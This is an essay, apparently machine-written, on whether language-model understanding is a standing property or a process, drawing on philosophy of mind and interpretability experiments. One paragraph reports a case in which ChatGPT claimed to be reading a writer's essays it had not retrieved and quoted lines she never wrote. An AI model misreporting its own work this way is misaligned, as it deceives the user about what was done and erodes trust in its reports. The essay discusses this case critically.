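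| A partner (Noller; Coeckelbergh and Gunkel) | Look at her exchange with her teacher | Look at her work with colleagues and tools | Look at what it and its user do together |
| A community's standards (Stokhof) | Probably understands, for a pupil | Needs to show more than this | Undecided: it depends on its place in our practices |
| Normative standing (Brandom, as Fenoglio applies him) | Must answer for what she says | Must answer for it, perhaps in court | Has none: whoever relies on the answer must justify it |

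On Stokhof's account, we judge the engineer more harshly than the pupil for writing the same thing because people expect more of her, which seems right. Most of the accounts also let us judge the model without asking it another question about calculus. Current models can usually handle the tennis ball and the professor's puzzle, so a critic who relies on these relations can't be objecting to the quality of the answers.

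### Grandmothers and banknotes

Property theorists can reply that relational properties are still properties. When a woman's daughter gives birth in another city, the woman becomes a grandmother even if nothing inside her changes. The Bank of England's paper £20 notes stopped being legal tender at the end of September 2022, including those left in drawers. Being a grandmother and being legal tender are lasting conditions. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov compare meaning with economic value, which on Marx's analysis appears in exchange and isn't intrinsic to a commodity. But a house has value even when nobody is trying to sell it.

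The reply works against anyone who argues that understanding must be a process because it is relational. The status Fenoglio describes is a property, and so is meeting the standard for engineers, which an engineer does even while asleep. Noller says that intelligence is a process, but he needs his claims about activity to show this, because being relational doesn't make something a process.

Stokhof's main claim still stands, however, because he was objecting to the idea that understanding is an *individual* property. If he is right, scientists who examined only a brain or a set of weights couldn't tell whether the person or model understood calculus, just as a chemist who examined only the paper and ink couldn't tell whether a banknote was legal tender.

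### Can a community be wrong?

In 1904, a commission investigated a German horse called Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to tiny movements that the questioner made without noticing. People concluded that Hans had never understood arithmetic. If the community's verdict had given him understanding, they should have concluded that he had understood arithmetic until Pfungst's findings changed the verdict.

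Stokhof can avoid this result because he holds that people sometimes use concepts wrongly, that a practice must have a point, and that nature limits which practices are possible. For example, a community that accepted engineers who couldn't calculate would soon have unsafe bridges. He describes his view as pluralism without relativism.

But Stokhof also defends a young philosopher who said that we can decide whether animals hear, since "it's our word". Jerry Fodor mocked the philosopher, retorting that the question isn't whether we ought to be polite to animals. Stokhof replies that no essence of hearing settles the matter for us, although we may decide badly.

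Both are partly right, because a community can decide what counts as understanding arithmetic and everyone in it can still be wrong about whether a horse qualifies. Similarly, people decided how long a metre is, but they can be wrong about Mont Blanc's height in metres. Brandom also denies that a whole community's agreement settles what is correct. On this reading, a community sets the standard for understanding, but it cannot make something meet that standard just by agreeing that it does.

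Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have more difficulty here, because if truth itself comes out of the performance, it is hard to say what Hans's admirers got wrong. The two deny that "anything goes" and say that people must establish standards together and keep renewing them. Inframethodology's *ChatGPT Can't Write* points out that people can be wrong only if there are facts to be wrong about, and that writing like theirs often resists being read as making claims about such facts.

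The question will matter more if attitudes to AI change. Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, quotes Stokhof's prediction that people who grow up with AI much as they grow up with humans will have the same attitudes to both. Mollema finds this a good explanation of how people behave, but calls crediting models with psychological states a "functionalist temptation" because models lack the self-maintenance of living things. This view implies that a whole generation could be mistaken. Stokhof could answer that such a generation would be using a slightly different concept.

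### Two systems in the same relations

Suppose a school uses a language model as a calculus tutor, and the supplier replaces it overnight with a much weaker model under the same name. The pupils, the teachers, the rules and everyone's trust in the tutor stay the same. The new model still gets 29.4 for the dropped stone, but it gives a wrong answer when a pupil asks about a stone thrown downwards. The school's relations to the tutor can't explain why the new model does worse. The models' different training can, but only because it left them with different weights. An exact copy of the old weights would do as well as the original, although nobody had trained the copy separately.

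Stokhof can say that the two tutors have different abilities. He accepts that understanding involves inner representations and some physical basis, and denies only that it is identical with them. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes much of the property theorist's view that a lasting difference between the tutors explains their answers. Fenoglio gives neither tutor any standing, so his theory doesn't distinguish them. He could fairly reply that he was explaining who is answerable for the lesson, not why one tutor teaches better.

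Cases in which standing changes but ability doesn't are harder for him. Suppose the engineer loses her licence because of a clerical error. She can no longer approve designs, but she understands calculus as well as before. Normative standing is broader than a licence, and her colleagues may still ask for her reasons. But suppose they stop listening to her and treat whatever she says as noise. That would be unfair to her, partly because she still understands the calculus they won't let her explain.

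## How do functionalists and representationalists defend understanding as a property?

When the school's supplier replaced a good tutor with a weaker one, the lasting difference between them was in their weights. But no one could learn from a list of a trillion weights what the better tutor has that the weaker one lacks, and another good tutor might have completely different weights. Functionalists describe the difference in terms of what a system's states do, and representationalists in terms of what its inner structures stand for. The two views are compatible, and many philosophers hold both.

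### A role and what fills it

Functionalists distinguish a mental state's role from whatever fills it. A bicycle brake, for example, is anything that slows the wheel when the rider pulls the lever, whether rubber blocks that grip the rim or pads that grip a disc at the hub. Similarly, pain is roughly the state that injuries tend to cause and that tends to cause wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop. Worry and wishes are mental states too, so functionalists go beyond Ryle's "if" statements about behaviour by including how inner states affect each other.

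A small functional definition of understanding free fall might be that there are states F, Q and A meeting the first three conditions below, and that the system meets the fourth.

1. Reading about a drop, or seeing one, puts the system into a version of Q that depends on how long the object falls and how strong gravity is there.
2. If the system is in F, each version of Q leads to a version of A, and A varies with Q as the distance really varies with time and gravity.
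3. Being in A leads the system to give that distance if someone asks, and to look for a mistake if a measurement disagrees.
4. The system is in F.

With R standing for the first three conditions, the definition is

S understands free fall if and only if ∃F ∃Q ∃A [R(F, Q, A) and S is in F]

where ∃F means "there is a state F". David Lewis made definitions of this form familiar in the philosophy of mind, using a technique devised by Frank Ramsey. The definition doesn't specify what F is made of. In a student it may be a way in which her brain cells are connected, and in a language model it may be an arrangement of weights. (A fuller definition would also have to cover the student's willingness to answer, which the third condition takes for granted.)

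A student can be in F while asleep. Nobody is asking her about stones, so she isn't in any version of Q or A, but she will still work out the right distance if someone asks her tomorrow. On this definition, understanding is a standing state and therefore a property.

Yet the first three conditions all describe things that happen: a question arrives, one state leads to another, and an answer comes out. Removing every mention of a process would leave little of the definition. So the two views may be compatible. A system could understand something while it is idle, as property theorists claim, even if nobody can say what understanding is without describing an activity, as process theorists claim.

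Steward's objection to token states applies to versions of this definition that treat F as an item inside the student that acts on other items. A functionalist can instead treat F as a way the student can be, and read "leads to" as meaning that the student's being that way makes a difference to what happens next. The functionalist would then have to explain to Steward what making a difference is, but the definition would stay the same.

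### Does the property add anything?

A process philosopher may accept this definition and still object that the property adds nothing. Suppose someone has described in full how a model gets from questions about falling objects to its answers. She seems to learn nothing more when a functionalist tells her the model is also "in F".

Philosophers who believe in dispositions face a similar problem. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) calls the properties that make a fragile glass shatter the causal basis of its fragility. If that basis is enough to break the glass, it is hard to see what fragility contributes. Likewise, if a model's weights produce its answers, the fact that it has *some* state filling the role of F may seem to contribute nothing.

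Some functionalists avoid the problem by identifying understanding with whatever fills the role, such as a particular arrangement of weights, which clearly has effects. A drawback is that a student and a model that both understand free fall may then have no property in common. Others identify understanding with the property of having the role filled, and argue that this property explains things the filler can't. For example, if a mechanic replaces a bicycle's rim brakes with disc brakes, the rider can still stop at the lights, and the fact that the bicycle still has working brakes explains why. Owens (2014), who builds on Ryle, rejects the assumption behind both replies that people who attribute a disposition are picking out an inner state with a causal role. He argues that the attribution can still explain behaviour causally.

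The property also groups together systems that work in different ways. One student uses the formula to find how far a stone falls in three seconds. Another adds the distances it falls in the first, second and third seconds (4.9 + 14.7 + 24.5) and also gets 44.1 metres. A third pictures a graph. A process philosopher can say that all three are carrying out the process of finding the distance, which is true if one describes the process generally enough. Functionalists would have a better answer if two systems could respond alike to every question on a test and still differ in a lasting way that mattered.

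### Ten names and ten predicates

In a paper published in 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and one way of combining them, which allows 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". Two speakers understand all 100. One has a separate disposition for each sentence, while the other has 20 linked states, one for each name or predicate, and uses two of them together whenever she understands a sentence. Wright (1986) sets out and criticises this example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*.

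A test on the 100 sentences wouldn't distinguish the speakers, but they differ in how they learn, lose and revise what they understand.

| | 100 separate dispositions | 20 linked states |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting a new combination of familiar words | Has to learn it as a new sentence | Understands it straight away |
| Losing the state or states behind a sentence | Need not affect any other sentence | Affects every sentence with the same name or predicate |
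| Finding out that "John" now names someone else | Has to revise ten sentences separately | Revises one state, and ten sentences change |

Ten well-chosen sentences contain all 20 words, so the second speaker might hear only those ten and understand the other 90 when she meets them. If an injury destroys her state for "John", she stops understanding ten sentences at once. If it also destroys her state for "is bald", she loses 19 in all, since "John is bald" belongs to both groups. We have no particular reason to expect the first speaker's losses to follow this pattern.

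Evans intended "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense. To attribute one is to predict the behaviour and also to claim that an underlying state produces it. This is a fairly good answer to the complaint that the property adds nothing. A process philosopher can say that the two speakers differ only in the learning and forgetting they *would* go through. But they already differ tonight, when neither is learning or forgetting, and the linked states explain why one would lose ten sentences together.

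Wright doubted that Evans had shown these states to be about meaning. If scientists found a single brain state behind everything a speaker understands about John, they could list the meanings of the 100 sentences and add that ten of them depend on that state, without saying that the state concerns what "John" stands for. Wright also noted that a theory of the language needs 21 rules, because one must say how a name and a predicate combine, while Evans has only 20 states. These objections do not cast doubt on the lasting difference between the speakers, but they are a problem for representationalists, who want to say what the states stand for.

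Wright's own suggestion starts with how a homing pigeon gets home. One could explain this by writing a program that turns what the bird can sense into a direction to fly, and then investigating how its body carries out the program. The program's rules need not correspond one to one with separate states of the pigeon. That would suit language models, in which a single weight usually contributes to many unrelated answers. Wright admitted, however, that someone still had to explain what it is for a physical system to "embody" information.

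Martin Davies, who developed Evans's idea, described a speaker whose losses would misleadingly suggest that she had a single state for a name. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), she stores 100 separate entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two kinds of nutrient keep alive. Suppose one kind flows along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to a row fails, she loses all ten sentences about John together, exactly as if she had lost a single state for his name. But the entries fail together because they share a supply line, regardless of the information they contain.

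Davies therefore also looked at revision. The speaker with the grid can lose ten sentences through one blocked supply line, but a blockage is much less likely to revise all ten correctly when "John" comes to name someone else. The blog post suggests that someone could probably invent a cleverer nutrient story that imitates revision too. It also denies that Evans's "tacit knowledge" is any kind of knowledge, because speakers can't use it to justify what they say.

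Evans himself agreed that tacit knowledge of a language's rules isn't belief, because a belief can serve indefinitely many projects, while this knowledge serves only speaking and understanding the language. A rat that once fell ill from a poisonous food may avoid it, but its supposed belief leads to nothing else. A person who believes the food is poisonous might keep it from her children or, as Wright suggests, take tiny doses to build up resistance.

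Understanding free fall is more like belief in this respect. A student can use it to estimate the depth of a well by timing a pebble, or to write a quiz with plausible wrong answers. A language model can do both if someone times the pebble for it, so it passes a test the rat fails. But this doesn't show whether one structure in the model serves both projects, as a single belief would.

### Common causes in a language model

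Budding takes up Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which is meant to be stronger than conforming to a rule but weaker than having the rule written down. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to the rule that cats have pointed ears and to the rule that they have slit pupils. Its results don't show which rule it uses, if either. An old-fashioned expert system, by contrast, has rules that a programmer can read in a file. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some structure inside it functions as the rule, even though nobody could simply read the rule off.

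Davies sets three conditions for this. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, related responses must have a common cause inside the system (causal systematicity), and inputs that belong together must share a feature that brings them to that common cause.

He thought neural networks failed the last condition because the word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the network has no single feature that marks every input about coffee. Budding replies that the feature need not be identical each time. A language model represents words with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, so it tends to process them similarly. For free fall, the model would need to represent questions about a dropped stone and a dropped hammer similarly enough for the same structure to handle both.

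Budding's relaxation of the condition seems reasonable, since the feature's function is to group related inputs, and close similarity can do that. Whether they then share a cause is an empirical question. She cites an experiment in which editing one stored fact also changed a model's answers to paraphrases of the question, and she calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. She leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

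### What a look-up table lacks

LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two imaginary programs that predict how far things fall, differ much as Evans's two speakers do. If a programmer changes g in EQUATION from 9.8 to 1.6, all its answers change to suit the Moon, and the distance for a two-second fall goes from 19.6 metres to 3.2. She would have to replace every entry in LOOK-UP to make the same change, but this difference doesn't show up in the programs' test scores.

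Model-based accounts of understanding, which concern a system's internal structure, explain well why EQUATION seems to have the better claim to understanding. But Chen and colleagues point out that the right structure might make no difference to what a system does. If researchers found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say that she understood it. Ability-based accounts avoid this problem, but an ability extends beyond the finite set of answers that anyone can observe. EQUATION's good results in a vacuum might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized ones falling without air. Chen and colleagues think this is one reason to look inside a system even if understanding is an ability.

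They call an account that combines the two approaches a hybrid. The functional definition of understanding free fall is an example, because it requires a state that also has the right effects. By that definition, however, EQUATION doesn't understand free fall either. It meets the first two conditions, but it would never look for a mistake when a measurement didn't match its result. A functionalist could drop that requirement, or say that EQUATION has a small degree of understanding. Functionalism alone doesn't determine which roles matter, so two functionalists can agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether it understands.

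Representationalists want to know when a structure stands for something. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, gives a formula for one common idea, that a system's inner states should be related to each other as things in the world are:

R_Z(f(w₁), f(w₂)) ≈ R_W(w₁, w₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are two things in the world, and f(w₁) and f(w₂) are the inner states that correspond to them. R_W measures how closely the things are related, and R_Z measures how closely the states are related. For example, a two-second fall is more like a three-second fall than a ten-second one, so the state for two seconds should be closer to the state for three than to the state for ten.

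This condition alone is too easy to meet. The entries in LOOK-UP are real measurements, so they also stand in the right relations to each other. But LOOK-UP never uses those relations, because it only fetches a single entry, whereas EQUATION computes every answer from the relation between time and distance. Representationalists therefore have to add that the system uses the correspondence, which is a claim about what the structure does. Even that may not be enough, since Kim notes that a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

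In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a look-up table in which its programmers had listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever the user types, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person for as long as the list allows, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If he was right, even a complete ability to converse is not enough for understanding. If each conversation has its own entry, the functional definition excludes his machine, because no single state contributes to all of its answers about falling objects.

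Functionalists can't use all of Block's thought experiments. In another, the people of an entire nation use two-way radios to reproduce the functional organisation of a brain. As Kim observes, Block aimed this one at functionalism about conscious experience. Someone could accept that the nation feels nothing and still think it understands free fall.

Nobody could build the conversation machine. If a user could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of ten turns, the last turn alone would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) weights could not store such a list, so it must use the same weights for many different answers. It could still have memorised answers to the common textbook questions about falling stones, which would take up very little room.

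### Patterns that people can use

Dennett's position lies between the two camps. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about falling objects and gets 988 right. Instead of listing every answer, one could write "d = 0.5 × g × t², except in these 12 cases". The shorter description works because there is a pattern in the answers, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

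Dennett thought that beliefs were patterns in behaviour, which people find by assuming that someone will act sensibly given what she believes and wants. People can also predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, even if they know nothing about its code. Property theorists can welcome the claim that such patterns are real and outlast any single answer, but the view also treats them as patterns in what happens, which process theorists can accept gladly.

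LOOK-UP is awkward for Dennett because, for the times in its table, its answers fit the short formula nearly as well as EQUATION's do. He can answer that the pattern ends where the table ends, and that questions soon go beyond any table people could build. Against Block's machine, he would have to rely on the fact that it is physically impossible. That reply may satisfy an engineer, who deals only with actual systems, but not someone asking what understanding is.

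Van Dijk and colleagues take a more pragmatic view in *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models*. They ask when it is reasonable for people to think of models as having understanding, given how the models behave and what role they have in society, and set aside whether that understanding is "real". A student may reasonably think that her AI tutor understands free fall if this helps her predict which questions it will get right. A hospital might reasonably demand stronger evidence before attributing understanding to a model that recommends drug doses.

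This is sensible advice about trust, and it is compatible with both sides. But it was reasonable for visitors to think that Clever Hans could do arithmetic until Pfungst tested him, and they were wrong. Evans's two speakers also differ in the same way regardless of what anyone needs to predict about them. If thinking of a model as understanding free fall keeps producing good predictions, something should explain that success, and functionalists propose that state F does.

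### Searle's room

Searle also treats understanding as a property, but he denies that a program can produce it. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man looks up Chinese characters in an English rulebook and sends back other characters, which people outside mistake for a native speaker's replies. Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet still understands no Chinese.

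If Searle's Chinese room argument works, functionalism about understanding faces a serious problem, because a program could specify states with all the required roles. The usual reply is that the man is only a component, like a chip in a computer, and that the whole room understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can respond that the man would have two sets of states that barely affect each other. If someone asked him in Chinese whether he was hungry, he would give the answer the rules produced, whether or not he was hungry. His sincere denial in English that he understands Chinese would therefore be poor evidence about the states that produce his Chinese answers.

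Searle also remarked that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched. His critics replied that a simulated calculation is still a calculation, since a program that imitates someone adding 2 and 2, and gets 4, has added them. Whether Searle's comparison holds therefore depends largely on whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. Understanding free fall seems closer to addition, because much of what we want from someone who understands it is that they get the right distances through the right relationship. Understanding a friend's grief may be closer to rain. The causal powers that Searle requires are also harder to look for than Evans's linked states, because Searle never specified which of the brain's powers matter.

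Kim argues that the Chinese Room owes much of its persuasiveness to an outdated picture of computers. In the thought experiment, a man follows a rulebook that somebody wrote in advance. Its symbols have no systematic relations to each other, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other word, and the man can't tell whether a question is about geography or emotions. But nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, and training gives related words related positions inside the model. Kim concludes that Searle's claim now needs support from something other than the image of the rulebook, though he doesn't conclude that models understand.

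Searle could reply that he needs only a program that a man could carry out by hand, and a language model is one. If the model uses a trillion weights for each token, the man has to do about two trillion multiplications and additions. At one a second, without sleep, a single token would take him more than 60,000 years. He surely wouldn't learn Chinese that way. But people's intuitions about ordinary rooms and rulebooks are probably unreliable for a system this slow.

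### Going whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold, contrary to Searle, that sophisticated language models have understanding, along with beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question, rather than from functionalism, and then rely on plausible connections between mental capacities. Answering a question implies knowing something, knowing it implies believing it, and a system that knows how to answer has presumably understood the question. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

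They also reject what they call the "Just an X" fallacy, the inference that a model can't understand because it is just a program that predicts tokens. They are right that this inference needs more support. People can understand free fall even though they are made of cells that don't.

The weak point is the inference that a system knows something because it answered a question. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree with Cappelen and Dever that if Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. But they regard meaning as "a low bar" that a text can clear even if the system that produced it has no mind.

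They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT assured her that it was reading every word, although it hadn't retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. Its sentences could be false only if they had their ordinary meanings. So "ChatGPT answered" may mean only that the words on the screen answer the question, just as a printed sign that says "Platform 4" can answer a traveller's question without knowing anything.

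Cappelen and Dever could point out that a sign can't answer a follow-up question. A model that has explained a two-second fall can go on to explain a three-second fall, then a fall on the Moon, and can correct the student's arithmetic. This is much better evidence of understanding than a single answer. But it is evidence of an ability, which might depend on one common structure or on many memorised passages, and a description of the conversation may be consistent with either.

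## What do experiments on language models show about lasting understanding?

Researchers can study what happens inside a model as well as the answers it gives. If understanding is a lasting property, some internal structure should recur across occasions. For example, the structure that helps the model calculate a two-second fall on Monday should also help it answer a question about the Moon on Friday. If understanding is a process that occurs while the model works, success should depend more on the occasion, including the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and how the computation happens to unfold.

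Neither expectation is a strict prediction, because a process can be regular, as the tides are, and a property doesn't always show, as when a fragile glass survives a fall. Still, some results would fit one view better than the other.

### Reading activations and changing them

The activations in one layer of a model form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to tell from this point alone whether the input has a certain feature. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations encode that a question about falling stones is set on the Moon. They run the model on many questions, record the activations, and label each recording by whether the question is set on the Moon. They train the probe on these labeled recordings, then test it on new questions.

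The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned and b is a single number. A positive result means "Moon" and a negative one means "not the Moon". Suppose there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. Activations of (3, 1) would give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe would report the Moon, while (0, 2) would give −3. In effect, the probe looks for a flat boundary with the Moon questions on one side and the rest on the other.

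If every Moon question in the probe's training set also mentions astronauts, the probe may learn to detect astronauts instead of the Moon. Even a good probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Someone who knew what to look for could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams.

Interventions test whether a model uses the information found in its activations. Researchers change the activations partway through a run and let the rest of the computation continue. If they push the activations across the boundary from "not the Moon" to "Moon" and the distance in the answer shrinks to a sixth, the model was using that information.

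### A bridge in the activations

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such experiments to argue that models can have three kinds of understanding. They assume that understanding consists mainly of grasping connections. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them, and principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that covers them all.

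Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Models seem to represent more features than a layer has neurons by letting the features overlap, so a single neuron rarely stands for anything recognisable. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. One feature they found in Claude 3 Sonnet became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was the subject.

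The researchers then held this feature at ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and cables.

This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, although forcing it so far out of its normal range reveals less about what it does in an ordinary conversation. Researchers also still disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features that a model really uses. But Beckmann and Queloz's description of the feature fits the property theorist's view very well. Researchers detect the feature in the activations, but the weights encode it, because they dispose parts of the model to become active in response to certain inputs. That disposition remains when the model is idle, even though the feature isn't active then.

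The weights can also encode facts. In the simplest picture, a large weight connects the Golden Gate Bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco, so activating one activates the other. In practice, the connection is usually spread over many weights, but it is just as permanent. But a model with only permanent connections could not follow a changing situation.

### The Othello experiments

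In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied whether a language model could keep track of the board in the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc then changes colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

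Li's team trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce moves that were nearly always legal, even in a branch of the game that the team had excluded from training, which accounts for about a quarter of all possible games.

The team then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Nonlinear probes, which can find curved boundaries, were wrong for as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network with random weights. This gap suggests that the probes didn't simply compute the board from traces of the moves, as a powerful probe might, because then they should have done about as well on the untrained network.

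The team then changed the model's activations so that one disc appeared to have the other colour, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions contained about 2.7 errors per position without the intervention and about 0.1 with it.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read the whole board almost perfectly when trained to label discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of by colour. The model represents discs from the point of view of the player about to move, so a disc's label changes every turn even when its colour doesn't. Earlier probes had been trained to detect colour, which made the information hard to extract and raised doubts about whether it represented a board in any useful sense. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar internal boards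 in larger and more recent models that they had trained on the game.

The process theorist can point out that the internal board exists only while the model is running. It changes with every move, and the game does not change the weights. If understanding a position means representing it, that understanding lasts only as long as the game. The property theorist can point out that the same weights produce an internal board every time, including in games nobody has played before. This lasting capacity explains why the model will follow the next game as well as it followed the last one.

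Both are right about Othello-GPT, because one is describing the exercise of an ability and the other the ability itself. "It understands this position" fits the first better, and "it understands Othello" fits the second. A conversation about falling stones also has something like a position. When the student asks about the Moon, the model has to keep track of which pattern they have been discussing, and it can do so only while processing that conversation.

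The endgame is a slight worry for the property theorist, however. Nanda's team found that the model seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb work well enough when few empty squares are left.

### Addition on a clock

For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz turn to another experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a very small network on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn of the clock plus 13, so the answer is 13.

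At first the network memorised the sums in its training set, answering all of them correctly but doing poorly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

When the team examined the trained network, they found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles, using rules from school trigonometry such as

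cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then gave every possible answer c a score, roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k takes five different values. For 55 + 71 and c = 13, a + b − c is 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

The network needs several values of k because a single one is too imprecise. With k = 1, the wrong answer 14 is only about 3 degrees off and scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. With k = 40, the same answer is about 127 degrees off and scores −0.6. Large values of k also give high scores to some wrong answers elsewhere on the clock, but these answers differ from one k to another, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

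At different stages of training, Nanda's team also disabled the trigonometric circuit to measure how well memorisation worked alone, and disabled everything else to measure how well the circuit worked alone. The circuit had formed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. The network's accuracy on those sums jumped only when the training procedure, which penalised large weights, had removed much of the memorised material. The jump resembles the moment when a person suddenly sees how a proof works, but nothing that sudden happened inside the network.

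This is probably the best evidence for the property view, at least for one small network. Like EQUATION, the trained network contains a general rule, which researchers could find in its weights as well as in its answers. The weights give independent support for attributing understanding to the network, the kind of support that opium's dormitive virtue lacked before anyone isolated morphine. But this network only does clock addition, and the internals of a language model that can also write a sonnet are much less neatly organized.

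### Many mechanisms at once

When Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, they found several mechanisms working in parallel. One estimated that the answer was around 92, another determined that its last digit was 5, and another that it ended in 95. Together they gave 95, though no single mechanism contained the rule that children learn at school.

The model recalls facts in a similar way. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, including football, while the name makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives. Othello-GPT also uses a mixture of mechanisms, including narrow rules that apply only when certain neighbouring squares are full and neurons that track how far the game has gone.

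Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. Some parts of the model only store memorised material. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues looked for weights that matter for a few inputs but hardly for the rest. Removing them suppressed the ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning.

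A language model can contain a mechanism that reasons correctly and still give the wrong answer. Take the argument that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. In traditional syllogistic logic, this is as valid as an argument concluding that all apples are fruits, but models are less likely to accept it. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form correctly. In the argument about institutions, other mechanisms respond to the absurd content and outweigh that circuit.

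The same model with the same weights reasons well about fruit and badly about institutions, and a process theorist would expect this kind of dependence on the occasion. The property theorist can reply with an example from the literature on dispositions. A glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped. Likewise, the model may have the capacity to recognise valid arguments even when something else in it interferes.

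That answer is reasonable for the circuit but less satisfying for the model as a whole, because the interference comes from inside the model. A glass with built-in bubble wrap would just be a tougher glass. If the interference nearly always overrides the circuit when the premises are absurd, it would be more accurate to say that the model understands valid arguments only when they are about familiar things.

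People rely on rules of thumb too, and many would also hesitate over the institutions. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but think that people have a distinctive ability to override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They conclude that we can't tell from a model's broad success whether it relies on such principles or on many shallow tricks, so its success doesn't justify the trust that similar success would justify in a person. For the property theorist, this means that an attribution like "this model understands addition" may be true because of several mechanisms rather than a single structure behind all the answers.

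### Taxi routes and orbits

Keyon Vafa judges understanding by whether a model has a reliable world model, and he has found models whose accurate predictions hid a poor world model. In 2024, he and his colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Almost every turn in the directions the models learned to give was legal, and the models also did well on existing tests of whether they had a map.

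Vafa's team added a stricter test. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are going to the same place, exactly the same turns are open to both, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. The models often didn't. When the team reconstructed the map that a model's directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran at impossible angles or crossed over others. The problem showed when the models were forced off their chosen routes. In one case, even occasional detours reduced the share of journeys a model completed correctly from nearly all to about two thirds. A model trained on random routes through the city did much better, presumably because its training data included far more of the turns that a sensible driver never takes.

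In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the movements of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their orbits very accurately. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. A model that had discovered Newton's law of gravitation should have led them to

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They found a nonsensical formula instead, and different samples of solar systems gave different ones.

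The further training tested whether the model applied Newton's law to a new task, which isn't quite the same as testing whether anything in the model corresponded to the law. The result still counts against the model understanding the law, because applying what one knows to a new task is much of what people mean by understanding. The model may have learned something closer to the patterns found by the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

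These experiments count against inferring a good world model from good predictions. They do not support process theorists, because a misunderstanding can be a standing state too. The taxi model's faulty map lasts just as long as a correct one would, so the model will get lost after the same kind of detour tomorrow.

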